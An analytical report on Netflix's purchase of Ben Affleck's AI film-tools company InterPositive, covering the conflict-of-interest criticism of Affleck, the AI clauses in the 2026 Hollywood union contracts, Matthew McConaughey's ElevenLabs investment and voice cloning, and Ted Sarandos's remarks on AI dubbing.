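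Some of the sharpest criticism came from The A.V. Club, an entertainment site. In March, its article *Netflix just bought the AI company Ben Affleck apparently founded* joked that Affleck was protecting human performers by selling his company to Netflix, and pointed out that the promotional video showed no footage of the tools in use. After Deadline reported on the patent application, a second article, *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks*, described a plan in the application to recruit "ambassadors" who would make AI seem normal to other directors. It also accused Affleck of switching from talking about costs to talking about "creators", a word that seemed to cover only the jobs he had held himself.

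Affleck's emphasis changed. He talked at length about lower costs at CNBC and still spoke of saving "a lot of money" on Rogan's podcast, but he did not mention cost in his written statement for Netflix. By October 2026, Fore reported, he was calling predictions of mass job losses propaganda. However, he had told investors in 2024 that VFX workers were in trouble, which suggests he was not trying to hide it.

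### Does the charge hold?

Affleck was not hypocritical about what AI should do, because the software he sold fit his stated views. He had said that AI could not write anything meaningful or make a whole film, but that it would be useful for expensive and tedious work, and his company's software was meant for that kind of work. No Film School's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Backed Startup Which Promises to Provide AI-Powered Tools* pointed out on the day of the sale that his recent criticism applied to video generators, while his company made tools for film-makers.

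Stephen Follows, who writes about film industry data, reached a similar conclusion after reading a 68-page US patent that InterPositive received in December 2025. According to *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company* (Follows, 2026), the patent covers a model that watches footage and labels how the crew filmed it, including the focal length of the lens, the camera's movement and the depth of field. Follows thought that only the most ardent opponents of AI would object to this. He is probably right, but a model that labels footage makes no pictures. Developers also use such labels to teach video generators to follow instructions, so the patent is weak evidence of how much InterPositive's other models invent.

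Affleck's consistency doesn't resolve the separate complaint about his financial interest. Even if he was sincere, listeners might have weighed his opinion differently had they known he stood to profit from it. He said AI could not make films by itself but would be very useful for particular tasks, and both claims suited a company selling tools for such tasks.

Affleck had some reasonable excuses. Startups often work in secret to keep ideas from competitors, and his critics accuse him of silence, not of lying. The December 2025 patent was also public and named him as the inventor, a month before he spoke to Rogan. But few people would have thought to search for "Affleck-Boldt", and the company operated under another name, Fin Bone LLC. He could also have said briefly at CNBC that he had money in an AI company, without describing its technology.

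Affleck also benefited from his silence, because the goodwill that Gizmodo credited him with came from people who thought he was an outsider. The blogger Govaere argues that Affleck's business position does not make him dishonest and makes his words "more revealing", because he is helping to shape the kind of AI that Hollywood may accept. That is a fair view of what Affleck has said since the sale, when listeners could take his interest into account. Before March 2026 they couldn't, so the accusation of an undisclosed conflict of interest is justified, even though the accusation of hypocrisy mostly fails.

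### Does it matter what kind of AI it is?

Affleck's defence distinguishes AI that helps film-makers from AI that replaces them, but some people in the industry want neither. Guillermo del Toro told NPR that he would "rather die" than use generative AI, in an interview carried in Michigan Public's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says 'I'd rather die' than use generative AI* (2025). It was published more than four months before the deal, so he was not commenting on Affleck or InterPositive. Dark Horizons' *Guillermo del Toro On AI* quotes him more fully, saying of "AI, particularly generative AI" that "I am not interested, nor will I ever be interested".

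A refusal that broad would cover a tool that fills in a missing shot as well as one that makes a film from a prompt. But del Toro was speaking about his own work, and he saw more danger in people's "natural stupidity" than in the technology. He also supports the Creators Coalition on AI, as does Affleck, according to The Decoder. A film-maker with del Toro's views would turn down InterPositive's tools no matter how open Affleck had been about owning the company.

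In Bounding Into Comics, Oduory complains that stars overlook the AI that threatens less visible workers, such as sound and video editors, extras and make-up crews. He extends this criticism even to James Cameron, whom he praises for keeping generative AI out of *Avatar: Fire and Ash*.

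## What does the deal mean for writers, actors and post-production crews?

Editors, extras and make-up artists, whom Oduory thought the stars had overlooked, have more at stake in the InterPositive deal than most stars do. The software does jobs that post-production crews do now, and if it can supply missing shots, it will also take work from the people who come back to film pick-ups. It doesn't write scripts, so it hardly affects writers. Actors are somewhere in between, because the software can change their performances or show them doing something they never did.

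### Whose jobs does the software do?

People earn a living from all of the tasks named as uses for the technology. The company listed "technical cleanup, continuity, lighting adjustments, or environment enhancements" (Screen Daily, 2026), and Bloomberg Law also mentioned adjusting colours.

| Function | Who does the work now | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing wires | Paint artists, who rebuild the picture behind the wire frame by frame | Hours on each shot, especially for juniors |
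| Relighting and colour | Colourists and compositors (artists who combine separate images into one shot) | Hours on each shot, and some reshoots of badly lit scenes |
| Replacing backgrounds | Rotoscope artists, who trace around the actors, and compositors | Hours on each shot, and some location work for the shooting crew |
| Reframing and repairing continuity | Editors, assistant editors and VFX artists | Small repair jobs that editors now send to VFX houses |
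| Supplying a missing shot | Actors and a shooting crew, who return for pick-ups | Whole days of work |

The last function could eliminate the most work each time a production uses it. Even a small pick-up day needs a camera operator, lighting technicians, a sound recordist, make-up and costume staff, and a script supervisor to check that the new shot matches the old ones. If software supplies the shot, an editor or VFX artist gets a little extra work and the production doesn't need that crew. But this function is also the hardest on the list for the software to perform, and Netflix admitted in March that the tool was unfinished.

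Many VFX artists live far from Hollywood. The Express Tribune's *Between a bot and a hard place* describes how artists in India, South Korea, the Philippines and Latin America painstakingly do colour grading, relighting and continuity fixes frame by frame. It puts the number of VFX professionals worldwide at more than two million and cites a prediction that entry-level workers will suffer most. That is plausible, because wire removal and rotoscoping are traditional first jobs in the trade. If software takes over these tasks, VFX houses will also lose a way of training future senior artists.

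VFX jobs may be safer than this suggests. The academic article *The Limits of Disruption* draws on news coverage from the first half of 2025 and interviews with VFX practitioners. It found that they valued AI mainly for early ideas and quick prototypes, but had trouble using it for finished shots, which must be precise, repeatable, consistent with surrounding shots and legally safe. The article concludes that generative tools redistribute work instead of replacing artists.

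However, InterPositive designed its software to overcome several of those obstacles. Training on a film's dailies should help with consistency, and the company filmed its own dataset partly to avoid copyright trouble. If the software works as Netflix describes, artists can take less comfort from earlier tools' difficulties with finished shots.

### Did the unions prepare for the wrong kind of AI?

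The day after the announcement, The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026) argued that union protections did not address this kind of tool. The unions had focused on AI actors replacing human ones and on studios using AI to avoid paying writers, and InterPositive "by design, does neither". The article said people are currently paid to do the relighting, compositing and continuity work that its software speeds up.

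The Hollywood Reporter made a similar argument in December 2024, in an article that the law firm Perkins Coie carried on its website. The magazine expected most job losses to be in post-production, because labour protections and legal and technical limits shielded actors, writers and directors but not other crew.

IATSE, the crew union, declined to comment on the purchase. The WGA, SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Editors Guild, which is part of IATSE, do not appear to have issued statements about it.

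The writers' and actors' unions had said much more about Netflix's bid for Warner Bros. three months earlier. The WGA wanted regulators to block that merger and said it would "eliminate jobs, push down wages", according to TheWrap's *WGA Calls for Netflix’s Warner Bros. Discovery Deal to Be Blocked*. SAG-AFTRA said any such deal had to produce more work, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Says Netflix’s WBD Deal ‘Raises Many Serious Questions’* reported. Neither statement was about AI tools. A merger of two huge employers leaves workers with fewer employers to choose from, whereas Netflix's purchase of a firm with 16 staff removed no significant employer. The unions could also raise AI directly with Netflix in their contract talks that spring, so their silence about InterPositive is not evidence that they approved of the deal.

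### Writers

The writers settled without a strike. WGA members ratified their new contract on 24 April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38 per cent), the WGA (2026) announced. It runs until 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual. The guild had focused on rescuing its health fund. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary of the deal "fairly light on language about artificial intelligence".

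The contract keeps the 2023 rules and adds one about training. Under the text published by the WGA (2026), a company must notify the guild if it grants a paid licence to a "non-affiliated third party" to train a "public-facing commercially available" generative AI system on writers' material. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including payment, "if any", but the clause does not guarantee that writers will be paid.

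This clause does not apply to InterPositive. Netflix owns the company, so InterPositive is not an unaffiliated third party, and Netflix has no plans to sell the tools to the public. Netflix could therefore train InterPositive's models on every series it owns without having to notify the guild under this clause.

A more useful clause requires each company to meet with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how the company uses and plans to use generative AI in developing and producing films. The guild can ask about InterPositive at those meetings, but the answers may be confidential and the meetings give it no power to stop anything. Its other AI rules are about writing. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members updated in November, mentions VFX technology only as an example of "traditional AI", which cannot count as a writer.

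The software could still affect writers indirectly. Pick-ups often need new lines, so a director who can repair a scene with generated footage instead may ask for fewer rewrites. If the repair includes new dialogue, somebody has to write it, and the 2023 rules protect that writer's credit and pay. Writers would gain if cheaper post-production led studios to order more episodes, as Affleck predicts.

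Writers may have a stronger objection to the open models that Affleck said his company had built on. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to Netflix and six other studios, calling on them to stop AI companies from stealing writers' work. If those models were trained on scraped films, Netflix now owns a product that depends on the practice the guild complained about. The guild would need to know which models InterPositive used before it could challenge that training.

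### Actors

SAG-AFTRA's longer talks began in February, paused after five weeks so that the studios could negotiate with the writers, and resumed on 27 April. The two sides announced a deal on 2 May, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026). Members ratified it in early June with 91.4 per cent in favour, Screen Daily (2026) reported. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

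Most of the publicity was about "synthetics", AI-generated performers that are not copies of any particular person. The best known is the "actress" Tilly Norwood. Studios agreed not to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". Union leaders told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this and other terms would keep the use of AI actors minimal.

According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the contract does not define that phrase. A producer must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic performer adds something that even a digital replica of a real actor could not. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can award damages above what a human would have earned for the role. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent" to studios.

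These rules match The Next Web's description of protections aimed at synthetic actors. They would apply to InterPositive's software only if someone used it to add a performer nobody had hired, and Netflix has not described that use.

The rules on digital replicas are much more relevant. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a guide for actors' representatives, explains that producers can now make a replica from footage shot for the film itself, without scanning the actor. The new contract makes clear that these replicas carry the same protections as scanned ones. InterPositive's film-specific models learn from that kind of footage, so anyone who uses one to generate a new performance by a cast member can no longer claim to be exempt from the rules because nobody scanned the actor.

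The contract also closes a loophole in the exception for post-production changes. Producers can use a replica to alter a performance without fresh consent if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now refers only to a script the actor had received by the last day of performing that scene.

Suppose an actor reads a letter in a wide shot, and the director later wants to generate a close-up with AI. If the close-up shows the same reading, the producer could argue that it stays within the original performance and needs no new consent. But if the director decides after the shoot that the character should burn the letter, the producer needs the actor's permission to generate that footage, even if a later draft of the script includes the burning.

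Payment depends on a similar distinction. Studios generally owe actors for the days of work that a replica replaces, so an actor could earn a day's pay for a generated pick-up, while the camera operator and make-up artist who would have worked that day would earn nothing. But the close-up of the same reading might count as an ordinary alteration, in which case the actor could lose the day's pay too.

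The contract covers less of what happens to the footage afterwards. Its rule on AI training closely resembles the writers' rule and has the same limits, so it would not require Netflix to notify the union when training InterPositive's models on dailies.

A separate rule requires producers to protect digital replicas from unauthorised use and limit access to those with a legitimate business need. It is unclear whether this rule covers a film-specific model, which has learned an actor's face but can also do many other things. If it does, Netflix would have to restrict access to the whole model. Other new terms restrict the use of replicas during strikes. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, producers will also need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language.

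### Who directs a generated shot?

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) reached its own four-year agreement with the studios on 9 June 2026. The DGA (2026) said the agreement established the director's control over AI-generated footage. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (DGA, 2026), the guild's advice to television directors, sets out the principle that "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera, a computer or something else.

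According to the DGA's companion guide to post-production, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), producers must offer an episode's director the chance to direct any retakes or added scenes, and must tell the director when and where each post-production operation will take place. These rules mean that a producer should not use InterPositive's software to add a missing scene to an episode without offering its director the chance to direct it.

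This covers the software more directly than anything in the writers' contract, and The Next Web could not have known about it in March. It makes part of Netflix's promise that artists will decide how to use the tool legally binding. But it protects the director's authority, not anyone else's job, because a director can work with an editor to create a close-up that no crew films.

The agreement also renewed a 2023 rule that a person must do the work of DGA members, who include directors and assistant directors. Employers will pay for a programme to help directors adapt to AI, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), a comparison of the new contracts by the law firm Jackson Lewis.

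### Post-production crews

IATSE negotiated its own AI terms in 2024. Under them, "no employee is required to provide AI prompts" in a way that would displace another worker covered by the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024).

Variety's *IATSE Agreement Clears the Way to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Tool* reports that the agreement also lets workers ask for a consultation about AI, assigns a committee to arrange training, and bars employers from outsourcing AI work to non-union labour. Older clauses on severance pay and retraining already covered jobs lost to "technological change", which includes AI.

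In the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), Ivy Kagan Bierman, who chairs the firm's entertainment labour practice, praised these terms. She said the union had thought the problem through "at a deeper level" because it had considered how one worker's use of AI could eliminate another's job. The terms show that The Next Web overstated its case, since at least one union had negotiated over AI and below-the-line work.

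Even so, the rule on prompts would do little to limit InterPositive's software. It lets a worker refuse but does not stop a willing colleague from doing the job. It also protects only people working under the contract. If Netflix asked an assistant editor to use the software to remove wires from twenty shots that would otherwise have gone to a VFX house in Mumbai, the rule would not protect the artists there.

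Many American VFX artists are in the same position. Their trade was mostly non-union for decades, and Marvel's in-house VFX staff voted to join IATSE only in 2023.

Pick-ups are a better test of the rule, because a Hollywood shooting crew usually works under an IATSE contract. An editor could refuse to generate a close-up, arguing that it would displace the crew. But the studio could reply that it had not yet hired anyone for that day, so there was nobody to displace. Severance pay has a similar weakness, because it helps people who lose continuing jobs more than freelancers who are offered less work, and most film crew members are freelancers.

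The Next Web was therefore wrong about what the unions had negotiated but mostly right about the result. No union contract prevents Netflix from using InterPositive's software to do a VFX artist's work in less time with fewer people. IATSE will have the next chance to change that, because its three-year contract expires in July 2027, while the writers' and actors' contracts run until 2030.

### Netflix's own rules

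In August 2025 Netflix also gave guidance on generative AI to the companies that make its films and series. A production could use the technology after only telling its contact at Netflix if it met certain conditions. The tools should not keep production material or train on it, and their output should be temporary and stay out of the finished film. Productions should not use AI to replace performances or "union-covered work" without consent. A production that could not meet every condition had to ask Netflix for further guidance and might need written approval.

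Netflix set those conditions in its 2025 guidance, before it bought InterPositive, whose software is supposed to train on dailies and produce images for the finished film. Under that guidance, Netflix would have had to look more closely at such a use.

The mention of union-covered work in Netflix's guidance for suppliers matters because it includes many crew jobs as well as acting and writing. But the guidance is weaker than a contract, because Netflix can rewrite it at any time and a crew member who loses work cannot take Netflix to arbitration over it.

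### Are more people being employed?

Affleck made his most optimistic claim about jobs in an interview with Bloomberg in the autumn of 2026. "It's being used on films now where they have the same number of people", he said of AI, and "in fact, more people technically are being employed." Fore compared this with US Labor Department figures showing that the motion picture and video production industry lost 49,000 jobs between 2016 and 2026, a fall of 21 per cent. That implies a drop from about 233,000 jobs to 184,000.

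Affleck could still be right despite these figures, because he was talking about particular films that use AI, not the whole industry. A film can employ as many people as before even if studios make fewer films. But he gave no numbers and, in the remarks that Fore quotes, named no film to support his claim, so it can't be checked.

The word "technically" also allows for a production that hires three AI specialists, and so employs more people, while its compositors work half as many days. Total days of paid work would be a better measure than the number of names in the credits. It would also test Affleck's 2024 prediction about visual effects, which The Decoder covered in *Ben Affleck says AI is "going to hammer" the visual effects industry*.

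The Labor Department figures also don't show that AI destroyed those 49,000 jobs. The decade included a pandemic, two long strikes and a drop in series orders from streaming companies, and AI video tools good enough for professional use arrived only near its end. The government also counts independent post-production houses in a separate category, so the figures miss many of the workers most directly affected by InterPositive's software.

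The unions mostly blame lost work on causes other than AI. In its summary of the new contract, the WGA (2026) attributes the loss of writing jobs to "industry contraction". The crews have put much of their political effort into trying to keep work from moving elsewhere. At IATSE's July 2025 convention, its president, Matt Loeb, promised to fight "a lack of work due to unfair competition", according to CineMontage, the Editors Guild's magazine. The guild co-sponsored a California bill to give tax breaks for post-production work, which CineMontage reported had passed a floor vote by 65 to 2. As part of their own contract deal, the directors got studio executives to promise to lobby for a federal film and television tax incentive.

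Tax breaks could bring work back from London or Vancouver, but they would not help much if software were doing the work. The unions' priorities suggest that, so far, they see competition from other places as more urgent than competition from software.

There is some direct evidence that AI is eliminating jobs. *AI and visual effects*, an article from Auckland University of Technology, cites a survey in which 75 per cent of 300 entertainment industry leaders said generative AI had contributed to eliminating, reducing or consolidating jobs in their divisions. The figure counts leaders who had seen some effect, so it could reflect thousands of lost jobs or a few merged roles. But it is hard to reconcile with Affleck's description of warnings about job losses as propaganda, because the respondents run the divisions.

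Employment could still recover if studios spent their savings on more productions. Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM Studios told Axios that his company was doing this with its savings from AI. If Amazon makes five films for the usual price of one, as Cheng said it could, crews would have as much work as before only if each film needed at least a fifth of the paid days that an ordinary film needs now. Some crafts might reach that level while others fell far short, and the jobs InterPositive's software is designed to speed up are among the most likely to miss it.

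## How does the deal compare with Matthew McConaughey's investment in voice cloning?

Like Affleck, Matthew McConaughey has a stake in AI. He has invested in ElevenLabs, a company known for voice cloning, which means training an AI system on recordings of a person so that it can speak new words in that person's voice. His case is easier to judge than Affleck's in one respect, because the voice he has let the company clone is his own.

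### McConaughey's arrangement

ElevenLabs presented McConaughey as an investor at its first summit, in November 2025, and announced that he would use its software for a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter, "Lyrics of Livin'". McConaughey doesn't speak Spanish, according to heise online's *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine license their voices for AI company*, so a clone of his voice reads the text. Neither he nor the company disclosed how much he invested.

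The announcement's headline called McConaughey a "new investor", but in the text he said he had been one "for several years now". TheWrap's *Matthew McConaughey, Michael Caine Partner With ElevenLabs to Produce AI Replicas* dates his work with the company to 2022, the year Affleck founded InterPositive. McConaughey, like Affleck, therefore probably had a stake in an AI company for years before the public knew. But he gave his best-known advice about AI three months after the announcement, when listeners could take his stake into account.

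McConaughey said at a February 2026 town hall with the actor Timothée Chalamet that moral objections to AI would not last because "there's too much money to be made", The Daily Dot reported. He advised performers to "own yourself. Your voice, your likeness, whatever you've got", according to *Matthew McConaughey sounds the alarm for artists in fight against AI misuse* (Roytburg, 2026). He had already secured eight US trademarks covering his image and expressions such as "alright, alright, alright", and he wants to approve every use of his voice or likeness.

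McConaughey's trademarks complement his investment, because a performer who can stop unauthorised copies can charge more for authorised ones. The advice also serves his interests as an investor in ElevenLabs, which benefits when performers license their voices.

### How a voice is cloned

ElevenLabs keeps much of its technical design private, but voice cloning systems generally work like this:

1. A developer trains a general speech model on recordings of many speakers, together with the words they are saying. The model learns how written text corresponds to sound.
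2. The system analyses recordings of the person it is going to clone, and turns what is distinctive about the voice, such as its pitch, roughness and rhythm, into a list of numbers.
3. For a quick clone, the system simply feeds those numbers into the general model. For a closer likeness, the developer continues training the model on a longer set of the person's recordings.
4. Someone enters a text, and the model produces speech in the cloned voice.

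A general model trained on Spanish speakers can combine their pronunciation with McConaughey's drawl. A person or another program has to translate the newsletter first.

*Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (The News International, 2026) cites the campaign group Save Our Voices, which says a convincing voice clone now takes about three seconds to make. Campaigners have reason to choose an alarming figure, and a closer likeness that needs more training will take longer. But performers can hardly prevent cloning by withholding recordings, because plenty of any working actor's speech is already public.

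The method, like InterPositive's, starts with a general model and adapts it to particular material, and it raises a similar question about what the general model was trained on. In 2024 two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it had used their recordings without permission to create voices it offered to customers. McConaughey consented to his own clone, but that doesn't show whether everyone whose speech trained the underlying model agreed to that use.

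### Michael Caine's licence

At the same summit, ElevenLabs announced a different arrangement with the British actor Michael Caine. Companies can ask to use Caine's voice in their own projects through the Iconic Marketplace, according to ElevenLabs' *Announcing partnership with Sir Michael Caine to newly launched Iconic Marketplace*. The only use ElevenLabs announced for McConaughey's voice clone was his newsletter.

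Quartz's *Alright, alright, alright* reported that McConaughey's voice would also be in the marketplace. That was probably a mistake, because ElevenLabs did not list him there and had good reason to advertise someone so famous. Blex Media's *You can now license Maya Angelou and FloJo's voice* also treats the two arrangements separately.

Under a licence like Caine's, the performer first lets the company build the clone, and then the performer or a representative decides on each request to use it. Blex Media reports that approval depends on the project's content, how it will use the voice, whether it suits the performer's brand, and the licensing terms. An actor could therefore accept a documentary and refuse a betting advertisement.

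Caine's voice also narrates books, articles and PDFs in ElevenLabs' ElevenReader app, according to ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Adds Well-Known Voices to Its Iconic Marketplace*. He could hardly approve every document that a user opens, so he must have given a more general permission for the app. The company did not announce his fee, how long the licence lasts or whether he can withdraw.

Many of the voices on ElevenLabs' marketplace, which the company calls "performer-first", belong to people who have died. More than 25 other voices were available at launch, including those of the writer Maya Angelou and the mathematician Alan Turing. Some voices are clones and others are reconstructions that draw on historical or archival audio, according to Techyes. The company works with estates and with agencies such as CMG Worldwide, which manages the rights of famous people. When the speaker is dead, consent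 comes from whoever controls the rights.

### Who has compared the two deals?

Few articles about the Netflix purchase mention McConaughey. Oduory's article in Bounding Into Comics does so in one sentence near the end, which lists his backing of ElevenLabs alongside Sylvester Stallone's of Largo AI and Jared Leto's of Captions. Oduory argues that investors are putting money into every type of AI, so Hollywood is short-sighted to treat generative AI as the only threat. ElevenLabs is an odd example, because software that produces new speech is generative AI.

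Moltenbrey wrote that many stars were going to great lengths to stop AI from stealing their likeness, and wondered whether Affleck was one of them or had decided, "If you can't beat them, join them". McConaughey, whom she didn't name, has tried to protect his likeness from AI and has also invested in voice cloning.

Winston reported that The Ankler wrote that Affleck's deal "points to a future in which performers are essentially IP". That describes McConaughey and Caine better than Affleck, who sold a company and its software. McConaughey has registered parts of his public persona as trademarks, and Caine has listed his voice so that companies can request it.

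### The two deals side by side

| | Affleck and InterPositive | McConaughey and ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| What the software copies | The look of a production, including its sets, lighting and cast | One performer's voice |
| Whose consent it needs | Usually the owner of the footage, and the actors for some uses of digital replicas | McConaughey's |
| Who earns money from each use | Actors in some cases, but crews have no announced royalty | No announced fee, since McConaughey uses the voice for his own newsletter |
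| Whose work it might displace | VFX artists, pick-up crews and extras | Spanish-speaking narrators and dubbing actors |
| The star's role | Founder and part-owner, now an adviser to the buyer | Investor and user |

The biggest difference is consent. McConaughey can decide alone whether to clone his voice, but a film's dailies record the work of hundreds of people. InterPositive's model learns from the work of the cinematographer who lit a scene and the designer who built the set, yet the owner of the footage can agree to the training without asking them.

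Neither star's main financial reward depends on how often people use the software. InterPositive's owners received their money from the sale, apart from any later performance payments. McConaughey gains if ElevenLabs becomes more valuable, and Blex Media put the company's valuation at $6.6 billion around the time of the summit. Of the three arrangements, only Caine's licence is set up to let a performer charge for separate projects.

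McConaughey's newsletter has probably taken work from few people, since he might never have paid for a Spanish edition with a human narrator. Dubbing films into other languages is a more serious matter, because studios have less reason to hire local actors if a star's own voice can speak every language. ElevenLabs began as an attempt to improve dubbed audio and by May 2026 was expanding its partnerships with studios, according to The Express Tribune's *Can Matthew McConaughey’s AI-backed ElevenLabs become Hollywood’s voice of the future?* (2026). Sarandos, however, thinks a human performance still matters in dubbing, as Business Insider's *How Netflix thinks AI can help it fight off rivals* (2026) reported.

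In its patent application, InterPositive predicts savings well beyond post-production. Besides halving the cost of visual effects, the software would cut spending on background actors and stand-ins by 70 per cent, on set dressing by 40 per cent and on the art department by 30 per cent, according to Moneywise. On a hypothetical below-the-line budget of $32.1 million, the company estimates a saving of $7 million, or about 22 per cent. These figures are projections, not results from a finished film.

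Affleck is also more responsible for his company's product than McConaughey is for ElevenLabs'. Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs, and there is no sign that McConaughey designed its technology or runs its business.

### Does ownership protect only the stars?

McConaughey's advice works best for people who are already famous. A trademark protects a sign that the public associates with one source, and "alright, alright, alright" qualifies because millions of people connect it with him. An audiobook narrator may have a beautiful voice and steady work but no phrase worth registering. Even with a registration, the narrator would need money to sue.

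Bargaining power matters even more. McConaughey said that companies would have to come to the performer and ask "Can I?", and that the performer could name a price or refuse. A company that wants McConaughey's voice has to do without it if he refuses, but a company that wants a pleasant male voice for a training video can ask many other actors, so an unknown actor who refuses may lose the job.

But fame doesn't reliably protect stars either, and it gives people more reason to copy them. Deepfakes have made Morgan Freeman appear to say things he never said, according to *Morgan Freeman says AI should do ‘what we actually are dreaming of’* (Lake, 2026). His production company is nonetheless bringing AI into its film-making, according to *Morgan Freeman’s Production Company Turns To AI After Unauthorized Voice Cloning* (Michelle, 2026). Freeman and his producing partner, Lori McCreary, are pressing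 for rules on consent and pay, which suggests that even a star with such a well-known voice doesn't think private ownership is enough.

Such rules could help people who aren't famous. In August 2026 more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed the Save Our Voices campaign for a legal right to one's own voice in the UK, The News International reported. If Parliament created that right for everyone, an unknown narrator would no longer have to prove that the public recognises their voice, but would still have to pay to go to court.

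Licensing can also work for ordinary performers when a union sets the terms. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA and Narrativ, an online marketplace, agreed to let the union's members license copies of their voices for audio advertisements. The actor approves each advertisement and can charge any price at or above the union minimum. Advertisers who use the agreement can still choose among many members, but they can't pay any of them less than the minimum. The agreement doesn't guarantee anyone work, and famous or fashionable voices may still get most of it.

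Extras, who have even less individual bargaining power, have benefited from union rules too. Oduory complains that studios could scan background actors, pay them for one day and use their replicas forever. SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of proposing this during the 2023 strike, which the studios denied. The contract that ended the strike required consent for such replicas, so extras now have a right that doesn't depend on being famous. But rules on replicas can't help extras who never get hired, and InterPositive's projected 70 per cent saving suggests there could be many of them.

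### Workers with nothing to license

The claim that lesser-known workers can't protect themselves through ownership is strongest for film crews. A compositor who removes a wire leaves no voice or face in the shot, and the studio normally owns the finished picture. A set dresser can't trademark the ability to make a kitchen look lived in. These workers have nothing to license, even though a model may learn from their work.

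Licensing by actors can even leave crew members worse off. Sardi (2026) reports in *Revolución en Hollywood* that by October 2026 stars were renting out their faces for scenes they did not attend. The star can earn a fee while the crew loses the work, as with a generated pick-up. At the town hall, Chalamet spoke of being "fiercely protective of actors and artisans", which goes further than telling people to own themselves, but he did not say how he would protect them.

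Crews therefore have to bargain over the work itself. In its 2023 AI principles, IATSE welcomed the technology as a tool for members as long as it does not eliminate their jobs, according to Duke University. Job protection is harder to enforce than a licence, and harder to win when work is scarce. Duke reports that production jobs in Los Angeles County fell by more than 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026. That decline came before Netflix bought InterPositive, but it leaves crews with less power to refuse the software when their contract expires in 2027.

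## What did Ted Sarandos tell Politico, and does the argument hold?

Ted Sarandos offered film workers reassurance in an interview that Politico published on 17 March 2026, twelve days after Netflix announced the InterPositive purchase. He argued that AI is worth using only if it makes films better, and that good films still need people. If he is right, Netflix has commercial reasons to keep employing skilled crews, whatever their contracts require.

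### The interview in Brussels

Sarandos was in Brussels ahead of a European Union debate on rules for streaming services. He wanted regulators to keep those rules simple, according to gmt8press' condensed account of the interview, *Netflix co-CEO discusses AI movie production and dubbing* (2026). Besides AI, Politico's Carrie Budoff Brown asked him about President Trump and the failed bid for Warner Bros., TheWrap reported.

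Business Insider, which has the same owner as Politico, quotes Sarandos's main point: "I don't think faster and cheaper matters if it's not better." He called this "the most competitive time in the history of media" and said Netflix had to do better with every release. He said AI should be "a creator tool" and described it as a rapid and important step in the evolution of production tools.

The claim that AI cannot replace people summarizes another of Sarandos's remarks and overstates it. According to Business Insider, he said that good content "still requires writers and actors and lighting techs". gmt8press presents this as an assurance that InterPositive's software will not replace those workers. But a production can require lighting technicians and still employ fewer of them. Sarandos's remark would still be true if a production that used to hire twelve now hired seven.

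Lighting technicians are a surprising example, because changing the light in a shot is one of the main uses of InterPositive's software. The technicians place and adjust the lamps on set, which the software can't do. But if an editor can correct the light afterwards, a production that is running late has less reason to give the technicians another hour.

### What he said about dubbing

According to gmt8press, Sarandos said Netflix had run extensive A/B tests on dubbing and that viewers who dislike a dub turn it off immediately. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares what they do. Netflix could, for example, offer two groups of Brazilian viewers different Portuguese dubs of a Korean series and count how many in each group are still watching after ten minutes. Because the viewers are assigned at random, a large difference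 between big groups almost certainly comes from the dubbing.

The results matter a great deal to Netflix, which says dubbed versions account for more than 40 per cent of the viewing of its branded Korean unscripted shows.

Sarandos told Politico that AI dubbing is "a lot cheaper", but that without a human performance "it actually runs down the quality of the production". The tests, as gmt8press describes them, show that poor dubbing loses viewers, but the account gives no figures and mentions no comparison between AI and human voices. The claim that AI dubbing is poor therefore seems to be Sarandos's own judgement. It is believable, because he was arguing against an option that would save Netflix money.

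Sarandos also expected AI dubbing to improve, with human voice actors helping to train it, according to gmt8press. Many voice actors in Germany had already been boycotting Netflix since January 2026 over a contract clause that lets it train AI on their voices without paying them, according to Fontana (2026), in *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*. Tilly (2026), in *Voice actors go to war with Netflix over AI training concerns*, writes only that the actors believe the clause allows this.

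Fontana reports, in an article published by the online retailer Galaxus, that actors who refuse the clause no longer get cast. Fontana also describes a fear that a model trained on many good performances could produce an excellent voice that resembles nobody in particular. Such a voice would threaten every actor's work without infringing anyone's rights, so consent rules for voice clones would not address it.

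Sarandos can sincerely value voice actors and still want to train AI on their recordings. He objects to AI dubbing because it lacks a human performance, which is what the recordings contain. If a model learned to imitate those performances well enough to keep viewers watching, his objection would no longer apply, and AI dubbing would still be cheaper.

He was more enthusiastic about using AI for lines that actors now record "months and months after the production". He predicted that film-makers would be able to recreate some of these lines "without having to call everybody back and redo everything", and that this would make for a better film. Recording only the words can require just the actor and a sound engineer, but filming the actor saying them can require a whole crew. Under the actors' 2026 contract, a producer may need the actor's permission to generate a line that was not in the script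 when the actor performed the scene.

Sarandos can consistently say that dubbing needs human performers and that software can recreate an actor's lines, because in both cases he is judging AI by whether the audience will notice. A dub replaces every word in a film, so viewers have two hours to notice that something is missing. But a recreated line may last three seconds, in the actor's own voice, between two lines the actor really spoke.

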